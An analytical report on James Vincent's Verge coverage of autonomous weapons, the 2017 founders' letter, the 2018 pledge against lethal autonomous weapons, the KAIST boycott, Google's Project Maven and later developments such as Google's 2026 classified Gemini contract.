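# James Vincent's reporting on autonomous weapons, Project Maven and the 2018 lethal AI pledge

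## James Vincent's coverage of military AI and the terms of the debate

James Vincent is a UK journalist who specialised in artificial intelligence (AI) as a senior editor at The Verge, a US technology news site. Vincent has since left the site, according to a biography on the website of the radio programme Science Friday. Vincent also wrote *Beyond Measure*, a book about the development of measurement systems and their effect on people.

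Between 2017 and 2021 The Verge covered the debate over lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and headline writers call them killer robots. A coalition of non-governmental organisations had already launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, governments had begun discussing the subject at the United Nations in 2014, and more than 1,000 AI experts had signed an open letter about it in July 2015. Technology companies and their staff joined the debate during the years The Verge covered it.

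Of the seven most important pieces, two certainly carry Vincent's byline. The writer of the others is unconfirmed, so this report credits those five to the site.

- 21 August 2017: The Verge's *Elon Musk and AI leaders call for a ban on killer robots*, on an open letter from company founders to the UN.
- April 2018: The Verge's story on a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its AI laboratory with an arms company. Newser's *'Regrettable' AI Move Spurs Boycott Against University* draws on it.
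- 24 April 2018: The Verge's *The future of war will be fought by machines*, an interview with Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write government policy on autonomous weapons.
- 7 June 2018: The Verge's *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons*, on the AI principles that Google published after a staff protest.
- July 2018: Vincent's story on a pledge by technology leaders not to develop lethal autonomous weapons, which MIT News lists under Vincent's name.
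- 3 June 2021: Vincent's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?*, on a UN report about drones in Libya. Extracts appear under Vincent's name in a Red Cross teaching case by Rešlová, in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.
- 14 October 2021: The Verge's *They're putting guns on robot dogs now* (2021), on a rifle mounted on a four-legged robot.

From March to May 2018, protests grew among Google's staff against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to label objects in drone footage. No story by Vincent on Maven from those months has been found.

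### The basic terms

In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the International Committee of the Red Cross described autonomous weapons in terms that do not require AI. Someone activates the weapon, which is then triggered when its sensors detect something in its surroundings that fits a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The user does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack. A mousetrap works the same way, since the person who sets it chooses the spot and the bait, but the trap closes on whatever steps on the plate.

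A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack before it fires. In 2017 The Verge described border turrets made by the South Korean company Dodaam Systems and armed with machine guns. They could technically identify and fire on targets unaided, but operators still had to authorise any lethal shot. In such a case, a rule keeps the person in the loop, and the owner could change that rule without building a new weapon.

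A supervised autonomous weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it, much as a driver using cruise control keeps a foot near the brake. If the person does nothing, the weapon still fires, unlike one that needs human approval for each shot. Some missile defences work this way because incoming missiles leave too little time to approve each shot.

A loitering munition is a flying weapon that waits over an area until it finds a target, then dives onto it. In his Libya story, Vincent compared such weapons to seagulls at the seaside, hovering above the crowd until there is something to strike. The standard example is Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s and hunts the radars of air-defence batteries. Crews often switch those radars off to avoid detection, so the Harpy can circle for up to nine hours until one comes back on.

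Much of the diplomacy has gone through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty in force since 1983 that restricts mines, booby traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. (The Verge's August 2017 report wrongly included chemical weapons, which have their own treaty.) *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) puts the number of member states at 128 in November 2026. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Many of those who want new rules ask for "meaningful human control", a contested standard under which people, not machines, should effectively decide on the use of force.

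### The founders' letter of August 2017

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, organised the letter and timed it to coincide with the start of formal talks on autonomous weapons. In December 2016, 123 countries had agreed to hold the talks, and 19 of them already wanted an outright ban. The talks were due to begin on 21 August 2017 but did not, because a small number of states had not paid their fees. Conn (2017) explained this in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter was still released, at an AI conference in Melbourne.

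Its signatories included Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, the DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. The Verge wrote of the founders of 116 companies, but 116 seems to be the number of people, since Conn put the number of companies at nearly 100 and two of the signatories were from DeepMind.

The founders felt "especially responsible in raising this alarm" because others might turn what they built into weapons (The Washington Times, 2017). They predicted a "third revolution in warfare", which The Verge explained as a change to rival gunpowder and nuclear arms. They feared that wars would be fought on a larger scale than before and faster than people can follow. They also feared that despots and terrorists could use autonomous weapons against civilians, and that hackers could turn them on anyone. They thought there would be little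 time to act.

Several supporters added their own arguments. Walsh spoke of an arms race. Bengio called the weapons an offence to "my sense of ethics" and thought they would also set back AI's good uses. Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher, focused on swarms of tiny lethal drones, which he classed as weapons of mass destruction. These arguments are independent, so someone who thinks a well-made autonomous weapon could obey the laws of war may still fear a cheap one in the hands of a militia.

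The Verge reported in its headline and first sentence that the founders had asked for a ban. Simonite (2017), in *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical*, called such headlines misleading in Wired because the letter contains no explicit call for one. It closes by imploring the treaty's members to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, pointed out in Fortune that the call for a ban came from the press release, although the article's own headline also attributed it to the experts. The Verge was therefore right about what the organisers wanted but loose about what the signatories had signed. The difference matters in a negotiation because a government could answer the letter with strict rules on use without agreeing to prohibit anything.

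The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2017) read the letter as a demand for diplomacy to prevent both the development and use of fully autonomous weapons, and wanted "stronger and swifter action" from governments.

### The humanitarian case for autonomy

The Verge's report covered the case for autonomous weapons in one sentence, saying that proponents think they could reduce battlefield casualties and tell civilians from combatants more accurately. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, laid out the argument much more fully in a 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts, though he did not ultimately side with the proponents.

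The argument for autonomous weapons is that a machine only needs to do better than the soldier who would otherwise decide, and soldiers are often frightened and badly informed. A soldier who meets a stranger who may or may not be a fighter may shoot at once, out of an instinct to survive. A robot has no life to protect, so it can move closer and return fire only if the stranger fires first. In Heyns's phrase, robots "can shoot second". The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep them within the laws of war. Better sensors might also prevent some of the mistakes that lead to atrocities.

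Some human rights groups have argued that an army with precise bombs should use them instead of cruder ones. If all this worked, then by the same reasoning an army with robots that were better at telling civilians from combatants might have a duty to use them, not just permission, and a blanket ban would lead to more deaths.

The claim about sparing one's own soldiers is weaker as an argument for autonomy in particular, because a remotely piloted drone already keeps its operator out of the line of fire. Autonomy adds protection mainly where an enemy can jam the radio link or events move too fast for a person to respond.

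Heyns doubted that machines could make the necessary distinctions in many settings. A robot would have to recognise that a man is wounded or trying to surrender. It would also have to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, a judgment that lawyers describe in terms of common sense and what a reasonable commander would do. Heyns thought a weapon set only to return fire on a conventional battlefield might meet these requirements, but one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

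Critics in The Verge's report raised a different objection, that governments will use the weapons more often if they seem cleaner. They cited the long American drone campaigns in the Middle East. A weapon that halves the civilian deaths per attack still raises the total by half if its owner attacks three times as often. As a precedent, Scharre told The Verge about Richard Gatling, who hoped that a rapid-firing gun would save lives by shrinking armies, since four people with one could match the firepower of a hundred, but armies added the guns and kept their soldiers.

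Another issue is who is responsible when a machine unlawfully kills someone. A commander is responsible for a subordinate's crime if the commander knew or should have known of it and did nothing. Heyns wondered whether commanders would understand the programming well enough for that rule to apply to a machine. If they would not, and the programmers and manufacturers also escape liability, no one is held responsible for the death.

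The last objection does not depend on how well the technology works. Heyns asked whether it is simply wrong for a machine to decide who dies, even if the person is an enemy fighter and even if machines save lives on average. The disagreement was still going in July 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a ban. Semafor contrasted his call with a roboticist's view that machines kill more discriminately than scared soldiers, and a philosopher's view that robots would relieve young people of the "moral burden" of war.

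The humanitarian case for autonomous weapons is strongest when a disciplined army installs the restraints and keeps them switched on. It does little to address the founders' fear of terrorists and despots using them, because they can leave out the ethical governor.

### Doubters, companies and the reporter's method

Some analysts share the campaigners' worries but still expect a ban to fail. Scharre took this position in the 2018 interview. He was uneasy about reducing human control over violence, but he thought the CCW's consensus rule made a treaty there impossible and that compliance would be exceptionally difficult to check.

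Technology companies also faced a commercial decision about which military work to accept. In June 2018, Google decided to refuse weapons work but continue working with the armed forces in other areas. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) records that the company dropped the weapons exclusion in February 2025.

Vincent's approach to these parties is easiest to see in the Libya story. He opens with the claim as other outlets have reported it, then quotes the passage it rests on from the original document. He then turns to specialists, who tend to complicate the question, often by disputing a word in it. His conclusion is narrower than the headlines that prompted the piece, and it may be only that nobody can yet know.

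The Verge's shorter news reports do less of this. The report on the founders' letter quotes the signatories at length, names no proponent of autonomous weapons, and ends with the founders' warning about Pandora's box. It also doesn't check the letter's wording, which would have shown that the letter does not call for a ban.

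## Whether a pledge not to build lethal autonomous weapons achieves anything

On 18 July 2018 the Future of Life Institute announced the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge at an AI conference in Stockholm. A year earlier, company founders had asked the United Nations to act. Many of the pledge's signatories had also signed earlier letters, but Vincent's July 2018 story pointed out that they had never before pledged individually not to develop such weapons.

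### What the signatories promised

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* is under 300 words. Its moral premise is that people should never delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. If they do, the blame for a death may fall on someone who did not choose it, or on nobody.

The pledge's practical premise is that lethal autonomous weapons would be "dangerously destabilizing for every country and individual". They would make killing easier, less risky for the attacker and harder to trace, which would suit an oppressive government, especially one that could link them to its surveillance systems. A single group could also start an arms race that governments lack the technical tools and institutions to manage.

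The signatories therefore promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. They also called on governments to create strong norms, regulations and laws against them.

Conn (2018) counted over 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 in the launch press release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*. By November 2025 the list of organisations had grown to about 260 entries, a few of them duplicates. Among the signatories, Vincent named Elon Musk, the three co-founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, and the researchers Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

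Google DeepMind also signed as an organisation. Its parent company Google did not, and neither did Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla. Most of the organisations that signed are small technology firms, learned societies, university departments and campaign groups, and none is a major arms manufacturer, so few of the signatories had any weapons business to give up.

### The case for signing

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, said the pledge showed AI leaders "shifting from talk to action" and carrying out a policy that politicians had failed to adopt. He said AI weapons that decide to kill people were as "disgusting and destabilizing" as bioweapons and should be treated the same way.

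A pledge could have an effect without the agreement of every government in the CCW. In 2018 relatively few people could build the best AI systems. If enough of them refuse to work on a weapon, it takes longer to build and costs more, and anyone who does take the job faces the disapproval of colleagues. A profession can stigmatise a kind of work long before a treaty forbids it, and the stigma may make a treaty easier to agree. Conn wrote that the signatories hoped to encourage lawmakers in this way before the next UN meeting, in August 2018.

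Signatories gave their reasons in Conn (2018), *About the LAWS Pledge*. One thought that AI could fail in "grave and subtle ways" and that armies should hold back until people understood how. Another doubted that strikes could be limited to "bad guys", arguing that any weapon eventually reaches rogue actors, and that these might include the governments that paid for it. The AI company Lucid went further than the pledge and refused to let its technology be used in any weapon.

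Refusing to build a weapon slows its development only if the people who refuse have skills that their replacements lack. Vincent reported that the technology was already widespread.

### The objections, and two test cases

Vincent raised that point as a problem for enforcing international law. He said another was that the countries doing most of the development, such as the US and China, have "no real incentive" to stop. Both are objections to a treaty more than to a pledge, since Bengio can keep a promise whatever China does. But they make it less likely that keeping it will change much, because somebody else can take the work. McFarland (2018), in *Leading AI researchers vow to not develop autonomous weapons*, similarly concluded for CNN that development would surely continue and that the refusal "may be largely symbolic". The Pentagon did not seem worried. Its spokesperson told McFarland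 that AI could reduce civilian casualties, and welcomed the initiative as a sign that the two sides needed to talk.

Paul Scharre, the former Army Ranger whom The Verge had interviewed that April, told the site that the pledge was unlikely to affect international policy. He thought policymakers lacked "sustained engagement" from AI researchers who could explain their concerns. His more damaging point was that most governments already agreed with the pledge's main promise, and that at least 30 countries already had supervised autonomous weapons to defend against rockets and missiles. "The real debate is in the middle space," he said, and he found the press release somewhat ambiguous about it.

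A gun turret in Vincent's story shows how much the pledge still allows. The turret picks out people to shoot but cannot fire until a human operator approves, and the operator simply approves everything. In the press release, Conn defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, target and kill a person without a human in the loop, so that "no person makes the final decision to authorize lethal force". A person does authorise the turret's shots, so an engineer who signed the pledge could build it without breaking the promise.

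The pledge's moral premise supports the opposite conclusion. If an operator approves a thousand targets out of a thousand, with two seconds for each and no information except the machine's recommendation, then the machine has in effect made the decision, and the operator is mainly there to take the blame. To close this gap, the pledge would have needed a test of what counts as a real decision, based on criteria such as how much time the operator has, what the operator can see, and whether operators ever refuse.

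The other case is a supervised missile defence. The pledge describes lethal autonomous weapons as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention", and a missile defence does this whenever its supervisor doesn't intervene. The pledge has no exception for defence, but Conn excluded systems that "merely defend against other weapons" in the press release, reasoning that "lethal" implies killing a human.

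That is a sensible exclusion, but it depends on the weapon's target, and the same battery may be able to fire at an aircraft with a pilot in it. The supervisor could still stop the shot, but nobody would have ordered it. The signatories never said whether a person who could have objected and did not is "making the final decision". McFarland mentioned the autonomous drones that Israel has sold to China, India and other countries for attacking radar installations. These raise a similar problem, because their target is a machine that may have a crew beside it, and they do more than defend against other weapons.

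The pledge is clear about machines that hunt people without human involvement, which few governments in 2018 admitted to wanting. It gives signatories little guidance on the systems that armies were buying at the time.

### The KAIST boycott

Vincent accepted much of this but still thought collective activism "can make a difference". His two examples from the preceding months were Google, which promised not to develop AI weapons after its staff protested, and KAIST, South Korea's leading science university.

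In February 2018 KAIST opened a research centre for defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, a large South Korean arms company. The Korea Times reported that the centre would join a global competition to develop autonomous arms. Korean media mentioned unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters, according to *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (Times Higher Education, 2018). Critics also pointed to Hanwha's record, saying that it made cluster munitions and that its SGR-A1 sentry robot was fully autonomous. Norway had excluded the company from its national investment fund on ethical grounds in 2008.

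Toby Walsh, who had organised the founders' letter, and other researchers asked KAIST's president for assurances but did not get them. Conn (2018), in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*, published their open letter on 4 April, five days before a UN meeting on autonomous weapons. More than 50 researchers from 30 countries had signed it, including Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects until the president promised that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

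KAIST vehemently denied any such plan when Times Higher Education contacted it. On 5 April its president, Sung-Chul Shin, said in a statement that KAIST had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons or killer robots. He also promised that KAIST would not conduct research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". On 9 April, the day the UN meeting opened, the 56 signatories called off the boycott.

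Outsiders do not know what KAIST had been planning, so they cannot tell what the boycott achieved. If the newspapers were right, 56 academics stopped a weapons programme in under a week. If KAIST was telling the truth, the centre's research continued unchanged and the boycott corrected a bad press report. Either way, the centre stayed open and Hanwha remained its partner.

There is better evidence for the smaller claim that the researchers' threat produced KAIST's statement. They had asked politely and got no assurance. After they threatened the university's international contacts, they got a denial within about a day and, within five days, a promise that sounded binding. The promise also repeats the exact phrase "lacking meaningful human control" from their letter, which a university president would be unlikely to come up with alone. Nobody outside KAIST could check whether the university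 kept its promise, and governments still disagree about what the phrase means.

### A signature and a threat

The boycott worked, as far as it did, because its signatories could withhold collaboration that KAIST wanted. Walsh called KAIST "the MIT of Korea", and a university with that ambition needs foreign colleagues. Google's staff had similar leverage because the company needed their labour. Both groups had a named target, a specific demand and the means to impose consequences for refusal.

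The pledge had none of these. A professor of logic who signed it gave up nothing, and nobody set a penalty for breaking it. It is much more like the promise KAIST's president made at the end of the boycott than like the boycott itself. Vincent's examples are good evidence that pressure can extract a promise, but he used them to support a pledge that nobody had been pressured to make.

He conceded that Google and KAIST remained free to build military AI for purposes other than killing, but concluded that a promise not to leave killing "solely" to a computer was "better than no promise at all". The word "solely" matters because the turret with the obliging operator also meets that standard. Still, his claim is modest and probably right, provided that nobody mistakes the promise for a solution. Signing requires no immediate sacrifice, but it can make a weapons contract harder to accept later,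 because anyone can quote the old promise. To find out what the pledge achieved, we would need to look at signatories who later received such an offer.

### Musk and the drone-swarm contest

In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize contest for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or typed orders into instructions for a group of drones. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported on 16 February that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI, Musk's AI company, were competing (*SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech*, 2026). Reuters (2026) could not verify the report and got no immediate reply from either company. Neither appears to have denied it since, so it is credible, but it rests on one outlet's sources. No result seems to have been made public.

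Critics responded to the report immediately. In *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, Tangermann compared it with the wording of the 2018 pledge and concluded that Musk was doing exactly what he had once opposed.

Musk has given no known answer to that charge. He came closest in late April 2026, while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI. His own lawyer asked whether an "AI-enabled robot army" that Musk had talked about was a military one. "No, we do not make any weapons," Musk replied, according to The Verge's live coverage (Robertson, 2026). But the phrase had come up in connection with Tesla, and his answer did not address the drone contest. When asked about SpaceX, Robertson reported, Musk said the company's planned share sale prevented him from answering. The Intercept's *Musk Warns of Killer AI* (2026) complained that he had raised a "Terminator" scenario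 in court but said nothing about the people AI was already killing.

Whether he has broken the pledge is a harder question than Tangermann allowed. *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that runs the contest, describes software for passing on human orders. One of the generals behind the contest insisted that the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. If a person chooses every target and the software only works out which drone goes where, the system is not a lethal autonomous weapon by Conn's definition.

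Other details are less reassuring. In the same announcement, an official said the software would directly affect the "lethality" of the Pentagon's autonomous vehicles. The Decoder reported in *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* that the later of the contest's five phases include acquiring targets and eventually engaging them. Breaking Defense quoted the guidance for companies at length in *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026). The guidance requires the software to keep working when it intermittently loses contact with its operator. One sample command is to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A drone that has lost its radio link would have to judge for itself what counts as a threat. Whether it is a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what it may do next,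 which the command does not specify.

A related Pentagon experiment shows how easily one system can fit both descriptions. In January 2026 a "leader" drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the company that supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. A signatory could have worked on the system as Auterion described it, but not as the narrator did, at least if the tanks had crews.

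It would be a weak defence for Musk to say that he signed as an individual and that SpaceX never did. He signed as SpaceX's founder and chief executive and promised not to "participate in nor support" development, and he can hardly run the company without participating in what it builds.

From what is known, entering the contest does not clearly breach the pledge's wording. It would be a breach if Musk's companies delivered software that let a swarm choose and attack people without anyone's approval, and the contest they have apparently entered could lead to that. They could have taken a more limited role. In *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, which was helping other entrants, would only translate spoken commands and would have no part in weapons integration or targeting. SpaceX and xAI were working on the whole project,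 according to The Decoder.

Musk has since taken a more direct role: on 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named him as a leader of Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare, alongside Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms company Anduril, and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026) quotes Hegseth as saying that the group would focus on "discovering, developing and fielding" the weapons of coming decades. According to *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026), the document authorising the study says that the US must "dominate" in new ways of fighting centred on AI, autonomy and robotics, among other technologies.

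Such advice need not break the promise either, because the group could recommend weapons that wait for human approval. But it is much harder to reconcile with the rest of the pledge, in which Musk called on governments to make laws against lethal autonomous weapons and described preventing an arms race in them as a high priority.

### DeepMind and its founders

Google had entered the same drone contest and got through the selection. On 11 February 2026 it told the government it was pulling out. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026).

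This is the best later evidence on the supporters' side. Google, the parent company of the signatory DeepMind, had a real chance at a share of $100 million and withdrew, apparently for ethical reasons. But this isn't evidence that the pledge caused the withdrawal, because nothing in the reports connects the review to DeepMind's signature, and Google also had its own history of staff protest to consider.

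The rest of DeepMind's record is harder to reconcile with the pledge. In February 2025 Google dropped the exclusion of weapons work from its AI principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new principles. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, the family of models that DeepMind develops, on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Tom's Hardware reported in *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* that the contract includes a statement that the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract also gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

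That contract is looser than the pledge in two ways. It allows autonomous weapons as long as the oversight is "appropriate", a word the Pentagon will presumably interpret for itself. And DeepMind promised not to support the use of lethal autonomous weapons, but it might never find out if the Pentagon put Gemini into one on a classified network.

Suleyman left DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's consumer AI division. In November 2025 the list of signatories still named him as a DeepMind co-founder, close to Hassabis, Legg and Musk. The pledge has no procedure for reviewing what signatories have done since signing or for removing names.

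## Google, Project Maven and the limits companies set on military work

Vincent cited protests at Google and KAIST as evidence that activism works. The Google protest is easier to judge because Google had a military contract and gave it up. The contract was for Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017. Maven's software did not fire weapons, but Google and its staff disagreed about how much that mattered.

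### What Maven did

American drones were recording more video than the military's analysts could watch. Maven's first job was to have software do some of the watching, according to Conger and Cameron, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo story that disclosed Google's involvement in March 2018. The process went roughly like this:

1. A drone films the ground, and the footage goes to a computer.
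2. Software that has learned from example images searches the footage for vehicles and other objects and labels them. The Pentagon wanted it to recognise up to 38 categories.
3. By matching its detections over time, the software can help follow a person or vehicle from one place to another.
4. An analyst reviews what the software has flagged and decides what it means. The result may be a report that nobody acts on, or it may help a commander choose a target.

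Google said it was giving the Pentagon access to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data. Vincent covered the disclosure for The Verge in *Google is using its AI skills to help the Pentagon*, and a source told the site that Google was also helping to configure the software. Vincent could not establish whether Google's engineers were only explaining a free tool or were writing algorithms for drone video, because of confidentiality agreements.

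Vincent also worried that drone operators would rely too much on flawed analysis and miss the computer's errors. That can happen even if a person makes every decision, because an analyst who has seen the software label trucks correctly five hundred times may not look hard at the next one.

The Pentagon wanted Maven to deal with a backlog of video, but the project's director, Lt. Gen. John Shanahan, also hoped it would spread AI through the whole department. Greg Allen, who had co-written a study of military AI, thought that before Maven nobody in the department "had a clue" how to buy and use the technology. Maven's chief, Col. Drew Cukor, told an industry audience in 2017 that the US was in an AI arms race and could get what it needed only by working with commercial partners. The Pentagon gave the team six months to get Maven running and was reportedly using the software against the Islamic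 State by December 2017.

### The argument inside Google

Google told reporters that the technology "flags images for human review" and was for "non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. She later called the work "low-res object identification using AI".

The protesting staff answered Greene in an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which Global News printed in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* (2018). They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war". They said Greene's assurances ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with the rest. They did not accept that Microsoft's and Amazon's involvement made Google's any safer, and they warned that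 Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire. The Arms Control Association was concerned that, in the longer term, Google's work could prepare the way for fully autonomous drone strikes. Once software can pick out targets, only a rule keeps a person involved in the decision to fire, as with the South Korean border turrets.

The staff were right that labelling contributes to targeting, since a military has to find a target before it can strike it. Cukor had talked in 2017 about people and computers working together to help weapon systems detect objects, which is hard to reconcile with "non-offensive uses only". But this doesn't settle whether Google should have refused the work. Someone who supported the war against the Islamic State could accept that the labels led to strikes and still want the best engineers working on them, because better labels may also stop a crew from hitting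 the wrong truck.

*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported on 4 April that more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed the letter. The total later passed 4,000, according to CNN. In mid-May Fortune (2018), citing Gizmodo, reported that about a dozen people were resigning. About two weeks later Google said it would not renew the contract (AFP, *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2018), and on 7 June it published its AI principles.

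The staff had asked Google to cancel Maven immediately and promise never to build "warfare technology". Google instead let the contract expire in 2019 and made a narrower promise.

### Was Maven allowed under the new principles?

In its principles, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for any weapon or other product "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also said it would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

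A Google representative told The Verge that the company would probably not have joined Maven if the principles had existed earlier. The site noted that the principles hypothetically still permitted a "non-offensive" project, but the representative said Maven was too close for comfort.

The wording supports either view of Maven. On the permissive reading, the software's principal purpose was to sort video. Most drone footage leads to no attack, and when it does, an analyst, a commander and a crew must all act after the software labels an object and before a missile is fired. The word "directly" seems to exclude such distant contributions.

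The strict reading depends on the word "implementation", which covers what the customer does with the software. If a unit used Maven's labels mostly to find people to attack, then the software's main use was helping to injure people, whatever the engineers intended. That help would also be fairly direct, because someone has to find a target before a crew can hit it.

Google also said in its principles that it would consider how easily someone could adapt a technology to a harmful use, and whether it was offering a general-purpose tool or building a custom one. TensorFlow easily passes that test because anyone could download it, but the "customized AI surveillance engine" that the staff described in their letter does not. Google had disclosed too little about its part in Maven for outsiders to know which of the two was closer to the work it did.

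Google's limit on surveillance was no firmer. It ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", but Peter Asaro, who had organised a letter from academics against Maven, objected that governments dispute those norms. In comments that Stanford CIS reprinted in *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*, he said that how Google applied its principles would matter more than the statement.

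Google therefore ruled Maven out more from caution than because of anything in the text of its *AI Principles*. The Verge inferred that Google would "play it safe" with future military contracts. That was a reasonable guess about Google's managers in 2018, who had just been through a staff revolt, but the principles did not guarantee it. Google warned in its PDF of the principles that the list of exclusions "may evolve".

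### Vincent's reading, and Maven without Google

In his July 2018 story, Vincent counted the episode as a success for protest, though he conceded that Google could still do non-lethal military work. Better evidence that Google's policy had changed came later that year, when the company dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Maven had reportedly been in part a trial for that contract. Google may have given up less than it seems, since Conger and Cameron had pointed out in March that Amazon and Microsoft sold cloud services for secret government data and Google did not. Still, few companies drop a bid for a contract that large and give their own ethics rules as the reason.

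Vincent was also right about the work that remained open to Google. In 2021 the company took on Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Weatherbed reported in a later Verge story, *Google scraps promise not to develop AI weapons*, that some employees thought both Nimbus and Maven violated Google's AI principles.

Vincent's story is weaker where he describes Maven as "non-lethal AI drone tools". That was Google's position, and the staff had protested because they did not believe it. The description also makes the episode harder to understand, because Google gave up Maven while remaining free to do non-lethal work.

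Maven continued despite the protest. Palantir, a data-analysis company that works closely with the US military, took over as its main contractor, and the programme grew from labelling video into a system that combines drone footage, satellite images and other data on one screen. In February 2024 a US Central Command official said Maven's software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, with people checking its suggestions. *The Bots of War* (Lewis-Kraus, 2026), in the New Yorker, discussed a book about a secretive military system, apparently Maven, that takes a user from identifying a target to destroying it in four clicks.

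The staff correctly predicted where the labels would lead, though another company took the work there. Google's withdrawal did little for the people under the drones. But the staff had mostly argued about Google's own responsibility, writing that they could not "outsource" it to third parties, and on that point they got much of what they wanted for several years.

### The weapons exclusion disappears

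When Google removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the decision in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and international bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also argued that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should build AI that "supports national security".

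The competition argument is the strongest. If authoritarian states are going to build AI weapons anyway, a democracy whose best engineers refuse to help is worse off. But this is mainly an argument for working with democratic armed forces, which Google's 2018 rules already permitted. To justify removing the exclusion, Hassabis and Manyika needed to explain why that work should include weapons, but they did not mention weapons. The argument from general-purpose technology has a similar gap, because a company can sell a general-purpose product and still forbid certain uses of it.

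Google replaced the exclusions with a promise to consider whether each project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks, and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", because this weighing had always been fundamental to them. Google had indeed promised in 2018 to weigh benefits against harms, but it had also made a separate promise not to build weapons, which it has since dropped.

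Human Rights Watch responded that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for law, since a company can drop them at any time. It was unsure how far Google had followed the old principles, but noted that workers had been able to cite them when they objected to a project. After February 2025, employees could no longer object to weapons work on the grounds that it broke the company's rules.

### The Gemini contract of 2026

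Google's April 2026 contract for classified use of Gemini allows any lawful purpose. One clause asks for human oversight of autonomous weapons and also covers domestic mass surveillance, but experts cited in Beatrice Nolan's Fortune article, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), said it does not bind the Pentagon. Google must also adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, took this to mean that Google would have to remove any safeguard in the model that blocked something lawful the government wanted to do.

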